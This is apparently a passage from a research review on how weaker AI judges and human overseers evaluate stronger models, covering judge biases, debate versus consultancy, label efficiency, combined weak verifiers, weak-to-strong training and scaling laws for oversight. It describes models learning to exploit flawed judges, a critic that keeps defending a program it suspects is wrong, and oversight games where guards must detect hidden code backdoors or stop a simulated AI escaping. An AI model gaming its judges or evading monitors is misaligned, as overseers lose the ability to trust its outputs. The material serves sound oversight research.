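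Predictability leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese. Predictability can also be a useful cue, since a model that has learned a fact will usually assign a higher probability to the true answer than to a false one.

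### Wrong answers from better models

A judge could also favor the style of capable models in general. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had eight models solve math problems and judge pairs of solutions. The judge had to say whether both answers were correct, neither was, only the first was, or only the second was.

When only one answer was correct, the judge did much better if the stronger solver had produced the correct one. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time when Qwen 2.5 14B had solved a competition problem and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B had not. On grade-school problems, it was right only 15% of the time when Gemma had the correct answer and Qwen did not. The 15% figure comes from just 20 judgments, but the pattern held across many pairs of solvers.

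Such a bias can look like good judgment. Qwen solved 93.5% of the 1,319 grade-school problems and Gemma 37.5%. Based on these figures, Qwen alone was right on roughly 750 problems and Gemma alone on about ten. A judge that always sided with Qwen would be right on nearly 99% of the problems that only one model solved, but it would miss Qwen's mistake on every problem that only Gemma solved.

A judge could score low on this test either by picking the stronger solver's wrong answer or by saying that both answers were correct. In some cases the judge was also the stronger solver, so it may have favored its own answer or repeated the mistake that led to it.

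Stephan and colleagues suspected that better models write more convincingly. They trained simple classifiers to predict four judges' verdicts from either the words in the two solutions or their grammatical patterns, such as sequences of nouns and verbs. The classifiers correctly predicted about 70% to 75% of the verdicts. But the verdict was "both correct" 50% to 55% of the time, so always guessing "both correct" would be right about half the time.

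The classifiers' success also does not prove that the judges relied on style. Words can show that a problem is easy, and then both solutions are probably correct and a careful judge would accept both. Comparing verdicts on polished and clumsy versions of the same solution would better test whether style affects the judges.

The judges were better at ranking models than at choosing answers. The large judges consistently identified the stronger of two solvers. But when Llama 3.1 70B picked an answer to each problem, its picks were on average only 0.3 points more accurate than the better solver's answers. Qwen 2.5 14B, the most helpful judge, improved on the better solver by 0.9 points. On average, having the judge solve the problem too and taking the majority answer worked at least as well.

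### How close this is to human familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues' experiment gives the best support for comparing predictable text with human familiarity, because people and models judged the same responses. The models' verdicts depended more on how predictable the text was than people's did. This resembles the way repetition makes people more inclined to believe a statement without checking it. But psychologists create familiarity by showing people the statement beforehand, whereas a sentence can be predictable to a model that has never seen it, because it uses common phrases in a usual order.

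Wataoka and colleagues also measured predictability without changing it, so some other quality of the text could have influenced the verdicts. Davidson and colleagues' experiment with invented facts is closer to the human studies because they controlled what the models had seen. The models then accepted both the old fact and its replacement.

Other comparisons with people are only analogies. Lu and colleagues liken their results to self-enhancement, people's tendency to rate themselves better than the evidence warrants. Goel and colleagues borrow the term "affinity bias" from research on recruiters who prefer applicants with skills like their own. A model that makes the same mistake as a solver will accept the solver's wrong answer even if it has no preference for itself or for similar models. Chae and colleagues' labels come closer to testing self-enhancement because they changed only what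 the judge was told about the source, but the change in scores does not show that the cause is the same in models and people.

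## Whether critics and debate help a weaker judge

A critic can help a weaker judge by making a specific claim that the judge can check. For example, someone without legal training cannot tell whether a legal brief is sound, but if a critic says that the brief relies on a ruling that a higher court later reversed, that person can look the ruling up.

In single critique, the simplest arrangement, one model writes an answer, another comments on it once, and the judge reads both. In a debate, two models argue in front of the judge, usually over several rounds. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer, and the judge can sometimes ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people are usually in this situation when they decide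 whether to accept a model's answer. Researchers use consultancy as the baseline for evaluating debate.

### Missing texts and missing skill

Many early experiments used reading comprehension tasks in which the debaters could read and quote a story, while the judge had to answer questions about it without seeing it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges in this setting. In consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. The consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so more persuasive consultants misled judges more often.

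A quotation gives the judge information it lacked, but an overseer of a stronger model often has all the information and lacks the skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations, adding math, coding, logic and questions about images to the reading task. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed when the judge could see everything.

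Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better than it is, because a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time gives the judge little reason to trust it. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, debate still convinced judges of wrong answers less often than consultancy did.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that could see the whole problem and the whole answer. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

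Each debate had four steps:

1. A strong model, the proposer, wrote an answer.
2. A copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed.
3. The proposer and critic each gave two speeches.
4. A weaker model read everything and accepted or rejected the answer.

In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic. Consultancy was a fairer baseline than in most earlier studies because no model had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

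The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. A judge that accepts every answer therefore gets zero on the "incorrect" score, which is half of the average.

| Tasks | Proposer and critic | Judge | Tasks the debater solves | Tasks the judge solves | Debate's gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 points |
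| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

Chance could explain the last two results but not the first three. In the three pairs that benefited, the main change was that judges accepted fewer wrong answers than in consultancy.

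The published error rates for Claude Opus 4.5 show what each kind of text added. It judged 72 correct answers and 47 wrong ones.

| What the judge read | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 47 of 72 | 19 of 47 | 0.62 |
| The answer and the proposer's defense | 69 of 72 | 33 of 47 | 0.63 |
| The answer and the critic's first message | 71 of 72 | 23 of 47 | 0.75 |
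| The full debate | 71 of 72 | 22 of 47 | 0.76 |

The proposer's defense led the judge to accept 22 more correct answers but also 14 more wrong ones, so it made the judge more lenient but not much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When the judge saw the critic's first message, it accepted nearly all the correct answers and only four more wrong ones than when it saw the answer alone.

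In the three pairs that benefited, judges gave the same verdict with or without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. For the Opus pair, stopping after the first critique roughly halved the cost. More text alone was not enough to help the judges. When two consultants each defended their own answer, the judge Qwen3.5-35B did not improve detectably and Qwen3-4B got worse.

### What separated the pairs

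All the debaters were better at judging answers than at solving the problems. They solved between 60% and 74% of the tasks, and as critics they gave the right verdict between 76% and 91% of the time. A critic that agreed with every answer would have been right only as often as the proposer, so these critics had some ability to spot wrong answers. But the critics in the two pairs where debate made no difference had this ability too.

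Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also had to classify the same answers better than the judge. The critic did so in the three pairs that benefited, and a judge that read its message scored within three points of it. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge working alone, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points, so these judges had little to gain.

The judges also differed in how they used the critic's message. A judge could test the critic's claims against the problem, for example by running a counterexample through the code, or repeat or believe them without testing. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of the verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The judges that benefited had done so in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, in both consultancy and full debate. Between consultancy and debate, the share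 fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B.

A weak judge would also give better verdicts if it believed a much better critic without checking its claims. But the judges that checked less had critics no better than themselves, so believing those critics could not have helped much. There were only five pairs, and the two with less checking were also the two without a better critic, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of the critic's quality. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

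Further tests on one pair support the idea that the critic's advantage matters. When the researchers replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The larger judge did much better than the smaller one without a critic and about as well with one. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also reduced the gain, to 7.3 points. The original instructions had told it to treat the proposer's defense as biased, and in consultancy it had rejected too many correct programs. About half of the 14-point gain therefore came from instructions that made the judge less accurate when it had no critic.

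### A tree with an impossible total

In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must arrange *n* points into a tree, with one point as the root and every other point hanging from another. A point's subtree is the point itself plus everything below it. The subtree sizes must add up to *s*, and if no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

The total is smallest when every other point is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2*n* − 1. With three points, the minimum is 5. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, so it would try to build a three-point tree with a total of 3.

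When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, saw only the program, it traced the examples from the problem and one easy case. They all worked, and it accepted the program. The debate went differently:

1. The critic traced five inputs, wrongly passed one of them, and agreed with the program.
2. While preparing its first speech, it worked out the minimum of 2*n* − 1 and realized that the program might fail. It kept defending the program because it understood its instructions to forbid a change of position. This reasoning remained in the transcript.
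3. The judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The program printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5.
4. The judge rejected both the program and the critic's verdict.

Elasky and colleagues present this as a critic giving the judge an objection to check, but in the transcript the critic's official verdict was wrong, and a judge that relied on it would have accepted the program. The judge probably got the formula from the critic's reasoning, and it could confirm the formula with a three-point tree. Something similar happened with one of the grid puzzles. The critic noticed a suspicious second copy of the input in the proposed grid, but dropped the objection and agreed with the answer. The judge took up the objection, saw that none of the examples contained two copies, and rejected the answer.

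### A correct verdict for a false reason

The example of failure comes from Codeforces, a programming contest site. The program receives a whole number *n* and must find the fewest points to block on an infinite grid so that no path leads from the points within distance *n* of the center to the points beyond. The answer is 1 when *n* is 0. Otherwise it is four times the whole-number part of *n*√2, which gives 4, 8, 16 and 20 for *n* from 1 to 4.

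The proposer's program rounded *n* up to a power of two and multiplied the result by four, with a separate line that printed 1 when *n* was 0. Its output was right for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, but for *n* = 4 it printed 16 instead of 20.

1. The critic, gpt-oss-120B, correctly disagreed with the program.
2. Its reason was false. It said that the program multiplied *n* itself by four, and would therefore print 12 for *n* = 3 and 0 for *n* = 0.
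3. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, compared this description with the code and correctly found that the program did something else.
4. The judge then accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judge had even traced *n* = 10, for which the program prints 64 instead of the correct 56. It missed the error because it assumed the proposer's formula gave the right output.

This judge was right to dismiss the objection that the program fails at *n* = 0, because the code it was shown includes a line that handles that case. But it wrongly took the failure of one objection as proof that the program worked. Elasky and colleagues describe the counterexample as valid and say the judge invented the line. Their error is a reason for caution about the checking rates too, since those come from an AI reviewer whose labels no person had checked.

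### Rejecting a wrong answer and recognizing a correct one

A confirmed counterexample shows that an answer is wrong, but not which answer is right. Many debate experiments offer two answers, exactly one of which is correct, so a judge who can rule out one knows the other is right. An overseer with a single answer can't use elimination this way, and may have only the critic's agreement as evidence that the answer is correct.

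A critic's agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct when the critic misses fewer faults. The Opus 4.6 critic agreed with 70 of 72 correct answers and 24 of 47 wrong ones, so its agreement raised the chance that an answer was correct from 61% to 74%. The Gemini 3.1 Pro critic agreed with 74 of 75 correct answers and 10 of 45 wrong ones, which raised the chance from 63% to 88%.

The judge Gemini 3 Flash provides the best evidence that a judge can do more than reject wrong answers. It solved only 15 of the 120 puzzles on its own. In debate, it accepted all 75 correct answers and rejected 35 of the 45 wrong ones, so at least 60 of the correct answers it accepted were to puzzles it had failed to solve. In the worst case, the 15 puzzles it solved were all ones where it rejected a wrong answer, and its balanced accuracy on the other 105 puzzles would still be 0.83. A judge that could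 assess answers only to puzzles it could solve would score about 0.5 on those 105.

These puzzles suit a judge that cannot solve them, because the judge can still test a proposed rule on the example grids. In consultancy, the proposer's explanation gave Gemini 3 Flash a rule to test, which may be why it also did fairly well there, accepting all but one of the correct answers and rejecting about half of the wrong ones.

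The judge could have improved by checking the answers or by copying the critic. Its totals in debate were almost identical to the critic's, so a judge that only repeated the critic's verdicts would have scored about the same. Researchers could test which explanation is right by having the critic give false verdicts on some answers and seeing whether the judge still gets them right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes that the overseer accept an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often a false claim can pass. This rule does not depend on trusting anyone's verdict. If a false claim has at most a 20% chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has less than a 1% chance of passing them all. As with a certificate, someone first has to turn the answer into claims that the overseer can check.

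### Debates with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested debate with human judges on ten scientific and technical topics that few people would know well. They recruited 507 participants across all their experiments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

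| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would produce. Flipping a coin for the second answer would also have raised the group's score, by almost nine points. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the final 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance.

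Human judges had some sense of when they were right. In the pooled results from debates with one judge and with groups, 61% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. An overseer could use only the confident verdicts, but these were little more than a quarter of the total. Combining verdicts also helped. Majority votes within small groups were correct 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

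Results were mixed when models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. The larger models had mostly picked the right statement before reading anything, so the debates seldom tested whether they could judge beyond their own knowledge.

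### Finding the actual error

The critic in the grid problem was right that the program was wrong, but the error it described did not exist. A test that scores only verdicts would count this critic as correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most oversight research scores judges this way. It provides a collection of long solutions for testing whether judges find the real error, in subjects including medicine, math, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and, for most of the flawed ones, marked where the reasoning fails or explained why.

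A model has to judge whether a solution is correct and, if it is flawed, identify the same error as the expert. In one set of programming items, each argument gives the correct verdict on a program but misidentifies its errors, and the model has to explain what is wrong with the argument. Recchia and colleagues reason that a judge that rejects flawed solutions without finding their flaws may be relying on cues that stop working on harder problems.

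A critic can find a real error in a model's reasoning even when the final answer is correct. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues report that models often reached correct answers to math problems through steps that made no sense, even on Olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. The researchers therefore left math out of their main experiments.

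The researchers also had trouble with faulty answer keys. In their earlier debates about BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when they saw only the program and no debate. The researchers traced this to faults in the benchmark, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For January 1 to 10 that makes ten dates, but the test required nine, so a judge who accepted a program that followed the instructions was scored as wrong.

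Researchers can find and correct such mistakes when a task has tests. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with research proposals and experimental plans, which have no tests, but they have not tried this. They also did not train any of the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Such training would reward a critic for any objection that convinced the judge, including a false one.

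## What a weaker overseer can and cannot do for a stronger model

A developer can use a weak judge's verdicts to measure a stronger model, choose among its answers, or train it. If the judge accepts a wrong answer while measuring the model, the model's score is slightly too high. If it does so while choosing an answer, a user gets a wrong one. If it does so during training, the model becomes more likely to give that kind of answer again.

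### Measuring a stronger model

Correcting a judge's verdicts takes a sample of answers with true labels, meaning verdicts known to be right. These labels usually come from experts and are expensive, so a developer wants to know how many a cheap judge can replace. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on that number in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

In their setting, the developer has true labels for a few answers and the judge's verdicts on many more. The developer averages the verdicts over the large set, uses the labelled answers to estimate how far off that average is, and corrects it. The result is right on average but still depends on which answers happened to get labels. Let *r* be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, counting "correct" as 1 and "incorrect" as 0. However many verdicts the judge supplies, it can make each true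 label worth at most

1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels. No other unbiased method that uses only these scores can do better.

The judge in the first worked example accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones from a solver that is right 80% of the time. Its *r*² is 0.107, so 1,000 true labels with its help are as useful as 1,120 without it.

That judge's verdicts match the truth 80% of the time, as often as the solver is right. Dorner and colleagues show that *r*² is at most 0.5 whenever a judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the solver is right. Each true label used with the judge's verdicts is then worth at most two true labels used alone.

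The reason is that such a judge leaves at least half of the variation in the true labels unexplained:

1. Let *e* be the share of answers the solver gets wrong. The variance of the true labels is *e*(1 − *e*), which is never more than *e*.
2. Split the answers into those the judge accepted and those it rejected. In each group, let *g* be the share with the less common label. The variance within the group is *g*(1 − *g*). Since *g* is at most one half, this is at least *g*/2.
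3. Someone who guessed the more common label in each group would be wrong on a share *g* of it. Over both groups, this guesser must be wrong at least *e* of the time. Following the judge gives at least that many errors, because the judge errs at least as often as the solver, and always guessing "correct" gives exactly *e*.
4. The variance left within the groups is therefore at least *e*/2, out of a total of at most *e*. Since *r*² is the share that the verdicts explain, it cannot exceed one half.

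If a solver is right 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.09. At least 0.05 of that remains, so *r*² is at most 0.44 and a label is worth at most 1.8.

Actual savings were often much smaller. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, a label with a judge's help was worth less than two labels without one, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges helped more when they gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but a label was still worth less than two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

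Ranking models by a judge's uncorrected verdicts can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and scores other models by how often they agree with it. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. The judge disagrees with A on five questions and B on 15, so it gives A a score of 95 and B a score of 85, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that the order always reverses on yes-or-no questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

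Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, but using its answers as the key badly scrambled the ranking of ten leading models. A simulated judge that gave the right answer 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, left the ranking almost intact. Random errors shrink the differences between models by about the same factor, while a real judge's errors favor models that make the same mistakes it does.

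The limit of two doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the solver, where ε is less than 1, a true label is worth at most 2/ε. If the solver is wrong 10% of the time and the judge misjudges 1% of its answers, this limit is 20. With a judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts, a true label is worth between nine and ten, which is the value of 1 / (1 − *r*²) at these error rates.

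A judge can benefit from this exception only if it judges the solver's answers correctly more often than the solver answers correctly. Gemini 3 Flash met this condition in the debates about grid puzzles. It solved only 13% of the puzzles alone, but with a critic's help it misjudged just 10 of the solver's 120 answers, 45 of which were wrong. Its *r*² works out to 0.69, which makes each true label worth about 3.2 labels.

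The condition gets harder to meet as solvers improve. For a judge that misjudges 5% of answers, the limit is 12 when the solver is wrong 30% of the time, but falls to two when the solver is wrong 5% of the time.

### Choosing among a model's answers

Judges that are too unreliable to use alone may still be useful in a group. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines many weak judges. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 open models with at most 72 billion parameters scored the answers. These judges were a mix of ordinary language models and reward models, which are trained to score answers.

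| How the answer was chosen | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver gives more weight to better judges, whereas a plain average weights all judges equally. It identifies the better ones mainly from how often the judges agree with each other. It needs true labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how many answers are correct and to set cutoffs.

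A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose half the answers are correct, each of three judges is equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and their errors are independent. Judges A and B agree on 62% of answers, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 54%. If *a* is A's accuracy and *b* is B's, then

2 × (rate at which A and B agree) − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

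The three agreement rates give three such equations, which can be solved without knowing which answers were correct. Solving them shows that A is right 80% of the time, B 70% and C 60%.

The calculation fails if the judges share mistakes. Suppose C is a copy of B, so they always agree and are both right 70% of the time. The same equations would rate B and C as perfect and put A at 62%, although A is still right 80% of the time. Weaver's method also assumes that, once we know whether an answer is correct, one judge's verdict gives no information about another's.

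On the science questions, agreement among judges did help predict whether their verdict was right. *Weaver* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen) reports that individual judges were right 43% to 62% of the time. When at least 20 agreed, their joint verdict was right 91% of the time, compared with 48% when they split evenly. But adding judges helped less and less, because they tended to make the same errors on hard questions.

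On other questions, adding judges helped very little because they made the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed verdicts from eight of the project's language-model judges and found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of math problems were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one randomly picked judge with the majority vote of nine random picks raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of problems answered correctly barely changed. On science questions, where fewer wrong answers fooled most of the judges, the same change raised that share by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

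Iyengar also tested Weaver's combined score on a larger set of 646 science questions, answered by the older Llama 3.1 70B. The highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, less often than when relying on a single judge. On math problems, it was correct 86% to 93% of the time. A developer can't assume that a combination of judges that works on one set of questions will work on another.

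Weaver's judges were also not much weaker than the solver, Llama 3.3 70B, since several had about as many parameters. The results therefore show how judges can improve the output of a solver of similar ability, which is easier than overseeing a much stronger one.

### Why more attempts bring more accepted mistakes

The more times a solver tries a question, the more likely it is to find a correct answer at least once. In an example Iyengar gives, Llama 3 8B found a correct answer to 98% of a set of math problems when it had thousands of attempts at each. But its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

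With a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers, extra attempts also give it more mistakes to accept. Suppose a solver has a chance *p* of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the developer picks at random among the answers the judge accepts. Let *a* = *p* × TPR be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and let *A* = *a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − TNR) be the chance that it is accepted at all. After *N* attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct answer is

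(*a* / *A*) × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first is the judge's precision on that question, which does not depend on *N*.

A judge might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on a hard question that the solver gets right 5% of the time.

| | One attempt | Ten attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a correct answer | 4.5% | 13.4% | 13.6% |
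| Ends with a wrong answer | 28.5% | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| Judge accepts nothing | 67.0% | 1.8% | 0% |

Ten attempts triple the chance of a correct answer, but they also nearly always replace "no answer" with a wrong one. If the solver gets a question right half the time, the same judge would end up with a correct answer 75% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied this effect with programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used a standard set of tests as the judge and a much larger set to check which of the accepted programs were correct. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, so programs accepted after many attempts are more often wrong. Once they included a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. If the penalty was larger than the benefit of a correct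 program, the best number for a weak solver could be zero.

Automatic marking also inflated scores in math. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared it with marking by hand, and the gap persisted however many answers the solver gave. False positives were more common on harder problems.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted from weak solvers were wrong more often than those accepted from strong solvers. Iyengar found that tests accepted a larger share of a strong solver's wrong programs, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can be true because a strong solver writes fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass. Suppose all correct programs pass. If a weak solver is right on 10 of 100 problems and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.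 If a strong solver is right on 90 of 100 and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

For judges that give scores, part of this problem comes from the cutoff for accepting an answer. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more of the wrong math answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. When Iyengar set a separate cutoff for each solver so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared. The reward models had become more lenient toward the stronger solver, but no worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. Setting a cutoff for a new solver requires knowing which of its answers are correct. This adjustment isn't possible with a fixed set of program tests, which has no cutoff.

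### Training a stronger model on weak labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test of whether a weak overseer can train a stronger model. The OpenAI team trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling for the student.

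They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches the weak model has a PGR of 0.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels. Burns and colleagues explain that the weak labels only have to bring out knowledge the stronger model already has, much as a probe can find correct answers that a model never gives.

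The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to an overseer's work. The tests may also have been too easy, because GPT-4 had learned from text that contains human-level answers to similar questions, and no such text exists for questions beyond human ability.

In an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered much of the gap between the weak model and the ceiling when the two were close, but steadily less of it as the weak model fell further behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The student improves on its teacher by not copying it perfectly, but with too much training it starts to learn the teacher's errors as well.

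*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the usual three models and the usual measure, performance gap recovered (PGR). Calculating PGR requires a ceiling model trained on true labels, so researchers can measure it only on tasks where an overseer could have used true labels instead of its own.

### Random and systematic errors

Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model's errors depend on the question, which makes them harder to overcome than random errors. Suppose an overseer mislabels 20% of 1,000 programs. If the errors are random, the chance that most labels are wrong in any given group of 25 similar programs is about 0.04%. A student that learns the general pattern will therefore learn the right one and treat the errors as noise.

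Now suppose the overseer makes all 200 errors on programs that fail only on rare inputs, because it never tests such inputs. It labels all of these programs "correct", so the student learns that rare failures do not matter. Errors scattered more randomly would cancel out as the number of labels grows, but here more labels only give the student more evidence for the wrong rule. A capable student might even learn to predict the overseer's labels instead of whether the programs are correct.

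### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning can shift a solver's mistakes toward ones the judge accepts. Suppose a solver's answers are 50% correct, 40% obviously wrong and 10% wrong but plausible. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the obviously wrong ones and 60% of the plausible ones. In each round, the developer trains the solver to reproduce the mix of answers the judge accepted.

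| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 85% | 92% |
| Share of wrong answers that are plausible | 20% | 75% | 97% |
| Judge's true negative rate | 84% | 54% | 41% |

Training improves the solver a great deal, but it also removes the mistakes the judge could catch, so the same judge misses most of those that remain. A developer who still relied on the judge's original true negative rate of 84% would greatly overestimate how many of the remaining mistakes it catches.

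Accuracy rises in this example because the judge prefers correct answers to plausible wrong ones. If the judge makes the same mistake as the solver on a question, it may prefer the wrong answer, and each round then makes that answer more common.

This calculation shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how large it is in practice. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained with flawed judges may learn to exploit the judges' weaknesses, but they tested only answer selection, not training. They found that wrong programs that passed the standard tests followed naming and formatting rules less well than correct programs did, so a developer may be able to spot some of them by means other than those tests.

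### Judges that face newer solvers

Developers also train judges, and a judge's training data can go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to pick the correct one of two answers that the same solver gave to a math problem. They trained the judges on answers from older solvers that were right 17% to 26% of the time, then tested them on answers from newer solvers that were right 42% to 50% of the time.

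All three judges did worse on the newer solvers' answers with each of three training methods, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on those answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and the judges usually remained about as good at judging the older solvers.

Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new solvers. In 17 of 18 comparisons, they did worse on questions that were not in their training than on new answers to familiar questions, by up to 10.2 points. The new and familiar questions came from the same collection, so the judges had probably learned something about particular problems that did not carry over to others.

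An overseer can retrain its judge for each new solver, as long as someone can label that solver's answers.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances fall as the other model becomes more capable. They had language models play four games in which one model tries to get past another that guards against it. They rated each model separately in the two roles using Elo, the rating system from chess. A guard with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

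1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. A 400-point Elo gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success at a 400-point gap |
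|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, find the one hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful change hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. Shorter steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 85% of the time, all four work only 52% of the time.

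In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, the attackers' results improved faster with capability than the guards' did. More capable attackers were more likely to produce a working backdoor, but no better at hiding one.

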